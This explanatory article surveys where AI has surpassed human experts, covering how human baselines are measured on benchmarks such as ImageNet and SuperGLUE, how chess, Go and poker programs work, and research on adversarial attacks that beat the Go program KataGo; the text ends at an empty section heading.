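# Where AI has surpassed human experts, and which skills fall first

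## What counts as surpassing an expert?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs play chess, Go and poker better than any person, and they now outscore experts at competition mathematics. People are still better at other skills, such as manual housework. Forecasters study the order in which AI has surpassed people at different skills because it may indicate which work AI will do well next. One idea is that once AI masters a skill that takes people about ten thousand hours of practice, it will then succeed at related professional tasks. Any such forecast relies on the dates when AI surpassed people at each skill, and those dates depend on which people took the test and under what conditions.

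### How programs learn and how researchers test them

Most of the programs in these comparisons are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting these parameters. When a network learns from examples, it receives an input whose correct answer is known, such as a photograph labeled "beagle". An algorithm compares the network's output with that answer, changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions of examples. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, start their training the same way, with the next word of a text as the correct answer.

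In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, for instance for winning a game or passing a software test, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The program doesn't need to be given the correct answer for each step. In self-play, the program plays against a copy of itself, so the supply of practice games is limited only by computing power, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner does.

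A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that appeared in 2009, became the best-known benchmark in computer vision. In its annual contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if one of them matched the label. A benchmark's human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks.

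### Four standards

"Better than humans" can mean better than an average person, a typical professional, the best individual, or the best team with tools. AI can meet one of these standards decades before another. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, but programs playing alone did not overtake teams of a person and a computer until around 2017.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes measuring the average person's performance by testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. The education requirement matters because, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI could reach a "human level" based on everyone more easily than one based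 on healthy, educated adults.

Expert parity means performing about as well as a typical trained professional. Employers and patients care most about this standard, and a program can meet it while many specialists are still better. Some researchers use a higher standard within the same population. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

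"Superhuman" is best reserved for performance that exceeds the best individual's under stated conditions. Games suit this standard because rankings identify the best player and a match shows whether a program can beat that player. Few occupations have a world ranking, so a claim that a program beats the best practitioner usually means that it beat the best participant in the study.

The team with tools is the hardest opponent, and researchers seldom test against it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) attempts this comparison. It has language models build AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Two people also solved each task with an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. On most tasks the AI system scored below the better of the two human attempts, though neither side was consistently ahead. Two people are a very small sample. The AI side also used Opus 4.8, so the result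 shows more about what a person adds to the model than about how a person compares with it.

### Conditions that change the verdict

Time is the test condition whose effect has been measured most clearly. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about images, varying how long they could look and whether they read the question first. Each question in the main experiment had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. When participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat the lower human score and only 6 beat the higher one. Whether the other seven were above "human level" therefore depended on how the people were tested, which most benchmark reports omit.

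Tools can matter even more. One of the benchmarks in that experiment, V*, tests the perception of fine detail in large images. Its creators reported a human score of 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' participants reached 60.6% at best. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the item sets and answer formats differed. But much of the gap probably arose because the participants viewed the images on a screen of fixed size without a zoom function, which may have left some targets too small to make out.

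An average score also doesn't show how reliable a system is. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines a version of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue that could defeat a world champion and still lose to an amateur, and asks whether it is "good at chess". Any person who can beat a champion can also beat a beginner, but AI systems can fail on items that people find easy. A score of 80% may therefore depend as much on the test's mix of easy and hard items as on the system's ability, and it is a poor guide to how the system will do on a different mix.

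A program that matches a professional at a hundred times the price meets the standard but isn't much use to anyone. Cost also limits how well studies can measure human performance, because a good baseline takes many hours of skilled work. This probably explains most of the weak baselines in the literature.

### When did AI pass people on ImageNet?

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the most famous human baseline in machine learning. Labeling the images was extremely hard for untrained people, who often did not know that the right category existed, so the study used two annotators who had practiced. The first practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. The second annotator practiced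 on only 100 images, labeled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. About half of those errors came from overlooking the right category.

In early 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance. The human level was one person's error rate of 5.1% on a sample of 1,500 images. A sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of about 1.1 percentage points either way, roughly seven times the gap between the two error rates.

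The date when AI surpassed humans depends on which people are used as the baseline. AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, had five volunteers try the task for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81% (a 19% error rate). They were not a random sample, and each spent as long on the images as they had patience for. The following compares all these baselines with the best program of each year.

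| Human baseline | Human error | First year a program did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of five volunteers | 26% | 2011 (25.8%) |
| Median volunteer | 19% | 2012 (15.3%) |
| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Best of five volunteers | 11% | 2014 (6.7%) |
| Annotator with 500 practice images | 5.1% | 2015 (4.94%) |
| Both annotators combined | 2.4% | Not by 2015 |

The samples of images differed, and several of the margins are too small to be strong evidence. The last row also favors people. It comes from 204 images that both annotators labeled, and it counts an image as correct if either person got it right, so the pair had up to ten guesses where a program had five. Even so, the date when programs surpassed people shifts by four years or more depending on which row is used, although the programs are the same.

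*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with a better-trained group of people. In this year-long study, five of the researchers labeled the images. They practiced on a separate set, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and got help from a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience, because ImageNet contains 118 breeds of dog. About a fifth of the images have more than one valid label (a desk with a laptop on it, for example), so they changed the scoring to allow one guess per image and accept any label that expert reviewers had judged correct. On this measure the five people scored from 91.9% to 97.3%, and the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%. All five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015, so by this standard the original announcement came about five years too soon.

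The overall score also combined animals and objects, and people lost most of their points on animals and very few on objects. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, Shankar and colleagues found that the best labeler exceeded 99% while the best model reached 95%. On a new set of photographs, which other researchers had collected using the original procedure, the best model fell to 89% on objects while the best labeler stayed above 99%. A model can therefore match people on the overall score by doing well on animals, even if it is worse at recognizing objects.

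Finally, the answer key contained errors. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had a panel of five reviewers check all 676 supposed mistakes of one strong model. In 298 cases, or 44%, the model's answer was right or defensible, or the label was wrong. With the corrected key, the best model they examined scored 98.6% on the images from the earlier human test, against 97.4% for the best labeler. On objects, the labeler still led by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one image. So 2022 is also a defensible date for AI surpassing humans at this task, at least when the comparison is with the best of the five labelers. None of the labelers was a professional at the task, because no such profession exists, and nobody knows what score a gifted person could reach after years of practice.

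### What is wrong with most human baselines

ImageNet is a favorable case because several groups went back and checked its human score. Most benchmarks have one human score or none. Kang and colleagues audited the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks of questions about images. For 52 of the benchmarks, the reports gave no human baseline, and for about 28 more they gave a human score but not the number of people who took the test. Only one report stated a time limit. The audit covers one branch of AI. Missing documentation does not prove that the tests were careless, but it leaves readers unable to tell which ones were careful.

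A human baseline can rest on a small sample of the test. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The leading programs had passed the human baseline on six of them. The programs had answered the whole test, while people had usually answered 100 items per task. On one task, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, those 100 items were 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best program scored 92.4%. With 100 items, the uncertainty in the human score is about 6 points either way, so the data cannot show who was better.

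Pay and motivation also varied. Workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one reading task and $23.75 on several others, and for some tasks the pay is unknown. Most tasks were scored by the majority vote of several people, which removes individual mistakes and comes closer to measuring a team than a person, but one task averaged individual scores. Some of the official answers were also wrong. In one item, the passage states that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash one's hair with shower gel is yes. A careful reader would be marked wrong on this item, while a program that has picked up statistical quirks of the data may be marked right.

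Most of these faults lower the human score and so make the machine look better by comparison, but some have the opposite effect, as when errors in the ImageNet answer key caused models' correct answers to be marked wrong. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues rightly concluded that the evidence in their field did not establish either that language programs were superhuman or that people were still ahead.

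The remedy is mostly better record-keeping. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reports to give the number and qualifications of human participants, how the testers recruited them, and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

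### Who keeps count

Several projects compile these results, and each has the weaknesses of the baselines it uses. AI Impacts tries to date when AI passed a beginner and when it passed the best human performance on record. For ImageNet, it gives 2012 and 2015. On its page, dated October 2020, AI Impacts acknowledges that the second date rests on the annotator with the 5.1% error rate and that the limits of human talent at the task are unknown. Replacing that annotator with the best labeler from Shankar and colleagues would move the second date to about 2020, though under a different scoring rule, and widen the gap between the two dates from three years to eight.

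Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, charts the best AI scores on selected benchmarks against the human baseline for each. This makes progress across fields easy to see, but it presents a baseline from a handful of crowdworkers as equivalent to one from specialists. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs benchmarks and collects results for many models. Its data are most useful for comparing models with one another, and they cannot show when AI surpassed people on a benchmark that has no human score.

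A volunteer-edited online list has the widest coverage. It sorts skills into five grades, from "optimal", where no better play is possible, down to "sub-human". It separates programs that beat all people from programs that beat most people, which many news reports fail to do. But most entries include a year and no test conditions, and some grades are badly out of date. For example, speech recognition is still graded "sub-human" based on a 2017 assessment.

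## Which board games has AI won, and how?

AI programs have beaten top human players at draughts (checkers in the United States), Othello, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In all five, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on dice. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes most of the matches in the following table.

| Game | Year | Program | Human opponent | Score | Method |
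|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1995 | Chinook | Don Lafferty | 1–0, with 31 draws | Look-ahead search, hand-written scoring, database of endings |
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 3½–2½ | Look-ahead search on special chips |
| Othello | 1997 | Logistello | Takeshi Murakami, world champion | 6–0 | Look-ahead search, scoring fitted to data |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, one of the top four players | 4–1 | Search guided by neural networks |
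| Go | 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | The same, with further training |
| Shogi | 2017 | Ponanza | Amahiko Sato, holder of the Meijin title | 2–0 | Look-ahead search |

Some of these wins are weaker evidence of superhuman play than others. Chinook never won a match against Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who lost only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to Chinook. In 1994 Tinsley withdrew from their match because of illness after six draws, and Chinook took the title. In 2007, however, Chinook's developers proved that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a program that follows their proof cannot lose from the normal starting position.

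Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Over the two matches, he scored 6½ points to the machine's 5½, although IBM had doubled its speed in between. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitively superhuman chess to 2005, eight years after the 1997 match. TD-Gammon, a program trained by self-play, reached the level of the best human players at backgammon, a dice game, in 1992, earlier than AI did in any game in the table.

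### Looking ahead with a scoring function

Deep Blue, Chinook and the shogi programs combine a scoring function, which turns a position into a number, with a search function, which looks ahead to find positions worth scoring. In chess, the score depends mainly on which pieces each side has left, with adjustments for things like the number of legal moves and control of the center.

In a minimax search, the program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those replies, down to a chosen depth. It scores the position at the end of each line and works backward, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose the program can play A or B. After A, the opponent's two replies lead to scores of +3 and −5. After B, they lead to +1 and 0. A sensible opponent would choose the reply leading to −5 after A and the one leading to 0 after B, so A is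 worth −5 and B is worth 0. The program plays B, even though A could lead to the highest score.

The number of positions minimax must score grows quickly with search depth. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means scoring 35⁸ positions, or about 2.3 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work without changing the value of the best move. If the program examines B first, it already has a guaranteed 0, so once it finds the −5 reply to A, it can skip all the other replies to A. If the program always examines the best move first, it needs to score only about 3 million positions.

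Deep Blue used 480 custom chips to score 200 million positions per second. It also relied on a good deal of human knowledge. Engineers used a database of master games to tune the 8,000 adjustable parts of its scoring function, and three grandmasters prepared its library of openings.

A program using this method can miss anything beyond the depth of its search. In a 1990 game, Chinook made a mistake on its tenth move, and Tinsley immediately said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook's search didn't detect that the position was lost until 26 moves later.

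Programs designed like Deep Blue remained at amateur level in Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and important consequences often come many moves later, because stones stay where players put them and affect the game until the end. No one found a scoring rule for territory that was both fast and accurate.

### A neural network that guides the search

Go programs improved after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of checking every move. They still couldn't beat the best professionals. DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. These networks learned first from human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

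Its successor AlphaZero was trained without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules, started it from random play, and trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi and Go. For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the outcome, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

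To choose a move, the program runs many simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search hasn't yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program includes the estimate in the average for every move along the line. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give a common rule for choosing which move to follow at each step. It is the move with the highest value of

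Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that chose this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible but haven't been tried much. With c = 1 and N = 100, an untried move with a probability of 5% gets a bonus of 0.5. After nine tries the bonus falls to 0.05, and the search will return to the move only if its average value is good. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% starts with a bonus of 0.01, so the search may never try it.

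After the simulations, AlphaZero plays one of the moves it tried most often. When the game ends, training shifts the network's value for each position toward the actual result, and its move probabilities toward the share of simulations that tried each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would, so the network improves by imitating it, and a better network then makes the search stronger.

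AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialized processors generating the training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 to 40. None of these opponents was human, so the evidence that AlphaZero was superhuman is its wins over programs that were already stronger than people.

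The two methods have since partly merged. Zhou and Riis note that Stockfish 14, from 2021, still uses a version of the older search but scores positions with a neural network.

### How large is the lead?

The Elo system turns game results into ratings. A chess beginner has a rating of about 800 and a professional about 2400. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

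1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a 400-point gap this is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest official chess rating of any person, 2882, in 2014. In February 2026, the testing group CEGT rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 (Schüle, 2026, *CEGT*). The 730-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.825)), or 0.985, per game. Carlsen at his peak could therefore expect about 1.5 points from 100 games, which might mean three draws and 97 losses.

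This is a rough estimate, because Elo ratings are relative to the group of players who produced them. CEGT's ratings come from games between programs, while Carlsen's come from games between people. Even a single program's rating can vary widely between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 ratings of 3829 and 4093 on two lists for chess with altered starting positions, a difference of 264 points, although it ranked first on one list and second on the other.

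### Does a game's size predict when AI wins?

If programs win by looking ahead, games with more possible positions should take longer to master. Plaat's estimates of size allow a simple test.

| Game | Possible positions | Typical number of legal moves | Year of program's win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 10¹⁸ | 3 | 1995 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10 | 1997 |
| Chess | 10⁴⁷ | 35 | 1997 |
| Shogi | 10⁷¹ | 92 | 2017 |
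| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ | 250 | 2016 |

AI won the three smaller games in the 1990s and the two larger ones about 20 years later, so the broad order of the wins matches the games' size. But there are only five games, and they rank in exactly the same order by number of legal moves as by size, so the data cannot show which of the two matters.

The number of possible positions in a game is a poor guide to when programs will beat its best players. Chess has 10¹⁹ times as many positions as Othello, yet programs beat the world champions of both games in the same year. Go has 10⁹⁹ times as many positions as shogi, yet a program beat a top Go player a year before one beat the shogi titleholder. The order reverses if the standard is beating any active professional. A shogi program first did so in 2013, and a Go program in 2015, when AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui, the European champion.

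The method probably matters more than the size of the game. Techniques from chess programs also worked in shogi, but they failed in Go because there was no good function for scoring positions. Once a network could learn to score positions, size had much less effect. AlphaZero overtook its reference opponent after less than two hours of training in shogi, four hours in chess and eight hours in Go. These opponents were not equally strong relative to people, so the times don't measure difficulty precisely, but they are far from proportional to the sizes of the games.

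### The blind spot in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a weak program could reliably beat KataGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero and one of the strongest at Go. They trained the weak program against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes rather than to play Go well.

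The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture.

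The second attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo without the passing rule when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human in normal play. A visit is one pass of the search through a position, so more visits mean a deeper search. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

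The same attacker loses to human amateurs. People can also carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost always win. Other players later used the technique to beat several other leading programs.

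These results conflict with the Elo system's assumption that one number can describe a player's strength. A player who wins 97.3% of games should be rated about 620 points above the opponent. By that measure, the attacker is far stronger than KataGo, and KataGo is far stronger than the amateurs who beat the attacker.

"Superhuman" in Go therefore means better than the best people in the kinds of positions that arise in normal play. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result against any opponent from the usual starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every legal position. KataGo is neither, because the attacker beats it from the usual starting position. A match against a world champion is a narrower test, because even a very strong human may never try the moves that expose a weakness.

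### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began winning again.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had continued and grown. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The following table shows how new or retrained attackers performed against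 each defense, and includes the earlier test by Wang and colleagues.

| Defense | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, May 2023 version | 47% | 4,096 |
| Extra training, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Extra training, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

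All of these attacks used variations on the ring. People see only minor differences between the variations and can easily defend against all of them, but training KataGo on one did not reliably protect it against the next. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits per move.

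The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little compute, so training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

The failure of the vision transformer suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that always plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may seldom encounter the positions it misjudges. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or adapting methods from hidden-information games such as poker and Stratego.

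### Why self-play struggles with Nim

Nim is a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A player can find the winning move by writing each heap as a sum of different powers of two. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 become 1, 2+1, 4+1, 4+2+1 and 8+1, so 8 appears once, 4 and 2 twice each, and 1 five times. A player wins by always leaving the opponent a position in which every power of two appears an even number of times. Here the only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, which removes one 8 and one 1.

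Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and checked its network against the known solution. With five heaps, which allow 3,840 positions, the network correctly identified who was winning about 90% of the time. With six heaps its accuracy was just over 60%, and with seven it was close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Seven-heap Nim has 645,120 positions and draughts has over a trillion times as many, so a small game can still be hard for this method.

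The difficulty comes from the odd-or-even rule. Seeing half a chess board usually suggests who is ahead, but a single hidden heap in Nim can make it impossible to tell, so a network cannot start with a rough rule and refine it. Self-play makes this worse because it labels every position by who eventually won the game. Weak players often lose from winning positions, so many early labels are wrong.

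The program's Elo rating against its earlier versions rose for a while on seven heaps, even though its network could barely evaluate a position. A rising rating therefore doesn't show that a program has learned the principle of a game. The experiment used a small network and no more than 100 simulations per move, so a larger system might manage seven heaps. But Zhou and Riis report that adjusting the training settings helped little.

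Similar gaps exist in chess. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves. It had not found the win after examining over a million positions, while a traditional alpha-beta search would usually find such a mate almost instantly. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) presents the Nim results as a guide to where self-play needs help, not as a reason to discount its success in chess and Go.

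A better choice of input can help a network learn. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, trained networks on a million examples of Nim with 20 heaps. A network that received only the current board did poorly at finding the winning move, but one that also received the previous board learned to find it, provided that the previous board had been a losing position for the player about to move. In that case, the network only has to work out what the opponent changed and restore the balance. Riis gave these networks the correct answers during training, so it remains untested whether self-play could discover the same rule.

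## How did AI beat professionals at poker and other games of hidden information?

Chess and Go programs look ahead from a position that both players can see. Ordinary look-ahead fails in games like poker, where players hold private cards. A program using other methods beat four specialists at two-player poker in 2017, and another beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Since then, programs have beaten the best human players at games with far more hidden information. The results are less clear in bridge and Diplomacy, where players must also communicate.

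### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

The value of a poker bet depends on what the opponent believes about the bettor's cards, and so on how often the bettor makes the same bet with weak cards. In chess, a position has the same value however the players reached it.

Suppose the pot holds $100 in the last round of betting, and a player with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another $100. The opponent can pay $100 to call and wins $200 if the bet is a bluff, so calling is profitable only if more than a third of these bets are bluffs. A player who bluffs too often loses money to callers, while one who never bluffs wins nothing extra with strong hands, because opponents learn to fold. When exactly a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding and has no weakness to exploit. Good players therefore randomize their choices in the right proportions.

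A chess-style search can't find these proportions. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm show why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret. A search for the first player's best move assumes the opponent will reply well, which means choosing each option a third of the time. Against that reply, rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero on average, so the search may settle on rock every time, and an opponent who notices can switch to paper and win every game.

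Programs for these games usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats when one seat has an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, that player won't win on average either. But poker is complicated enough that human opponents make mistakes that cost them money, so a program can win without any information about their habits.

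### Learning from regret

The leading poker programs of the 2010s computed their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play. The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player actually earned. "Counterfactual" refers to the choices that the player didn't make. The version that Brown and Sandholm used works as follows:

1. The program plays a practice hand against itself, choosing at random at first.
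2. It goes back over each decision that one of the players made and works out what every other action would have earned, including the decisions that would have followed.
3. It adds the regret for each action to a running total for that situation.
4. When the situation comes up again, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret. Actions with totals of zero or less get no share.
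5. It switches to the other player and repeats the process over a huge number of hands.

Step 4 is called regret matching. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock and loses to paper, for a score of −1. Paper would have tied and scored 0, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won and scored 1, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. Rock's regret is 0. The regrets total 3, so in the next round the program plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

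Suppose it then plays scissors and loses to rock. This adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. The next mix is therefore 1/6 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/3 scissors.

The mix keeps changing because the opponent can exploit each adjustment with a new reply. But if both players learn this way in a two-player game like poker, the average of all their mixes approaches a Nash equilibrium. Poker programs usually measure regret against the average payoff of the current mix rather than the payoff of a single choice, which makes the updates less noisy.

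### From limit poker to six players

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others, over four rounds of betting. Limit hold'em fixes the bet sizes, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips.

Programs succeeded at the limit game first. Polaris, which the University of Alberta developed in 2007, narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a history of AI's progress at five skills. The win over the six was the first statistically significant one by a program over a group of professionals. In 2015 the same university's Cepheus essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, using a faster version of CFR to compute a strategy so close to equilibrium that even a perfect opponent could gain very little against it. Like the proof that draughts is a draw,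 this is stronger evidence of a program's strength than any match. But Cepheus wouldn't necessarily win the most money from weak players, because it doesn't try to exploit their particular mistakes.

Two-player limit hold'em has about 10¹³ decision points. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶¹, far too many to work through even once, so Brown and Sandholm (2017) built their program Libratus around a simplified game. This game treated similar bets as the same and, in the later rounds, grouped similar hands. In the third round, for example, it sorted 55 million hands into 2.5 million groups. Libratus then used CFR to compute a "blueprint" strategy for the simplified game.

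Libratus followed the blueprint only in the early rounds of a hand. Later, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards. The right way to play one set of cards depends on how the player would have played others, so Libratus couldn't treat the rest of the hand as a separate game. It looked for a new strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than the blueprint would, whatever cards the opponent held. In tests on smaller versions of poker, this technique cut the amount a perfect opponent could win by more than three-quarters.

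Overnight, a third part of the program identified bet sizes that the professionals had used often that day and that the blueprint handled poorly, then computed responses to them. The professionals' probing for gaps therefore helped the program fill them.

The table below compares the main no-limit matches. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes, and the margins are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

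| Program | Year | Human opponents | Hands | Program's margin | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico (two players) | 2015 | Four professionals | 80,000 | Lost by over 90 | Borderline |
| Libratus (two players) | 2017 | Four leading specialists | 120,000 | Won by 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus (six players) | 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | Won by 48 | p = 0.028 |

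Poker matches need so many hands because luck has a large effect on each hand. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that Claudico's loss was on the edge of statistical significance, although each professional played for dozens of hours. Libratus's p-value implies a standard error of roughly 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With only 10,000 hands, the standard error would have been about 140 thousandths, nearly as large as the winning margin.

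The human baseline for Libratus was unusually good. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou specialized in two-player no-limit hold'em, and they shared a $200,000 prize pool. Most of the money depended on how each did compared with the worst performer of the four, which gave them a strong reason to play well throughout the 20 days. Libratus beat each of them individually. The p-value for this result is calculated as if the hands were independent. That isn't quite right because both sides adjusted during the match, but it is unlikely to explain such a large margin. DeepStack, another program, had also defeated professionals at this game, but they were not specialists in it.

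Libratus's style surprised the professionals, especially its overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. The overbets probably show that people had underused a good strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead presents the win as an example of AI exploiting patterns in human expectations. This is probably wrong, because Brown and Sandholm designed Libratus to stay close to equilibrium rather than to exploit its opponents, apart from some overnight responses to bet sizes.

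With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each pick a point on a ring, trying to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each aim for a different one may end up close together. For six-player poker, they therefore gave up that guarantee and judged Pluribus by its results. They ran CFR for eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 at cloud-computing prices, and added a search that looked a few moves ahead.

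The 13 professionals had each won more than $1 million at poker. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reports that Pluribus won about $480 per 100 hands, and quotes Brown comparing this to what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players. A statistical correction for luck allowed far fewer hands than in the Libratus match, but the evidence is still weaker than it was for Libratus. In a separate test, according to Carnegie Mellon University, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost.

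Researchers built all of these programs for poker or similar games. The programs' results don't show how well a general-purpose language model plays, because a language model does not compute an equilibrium before it bets.

### Stratego and Fog of War chess

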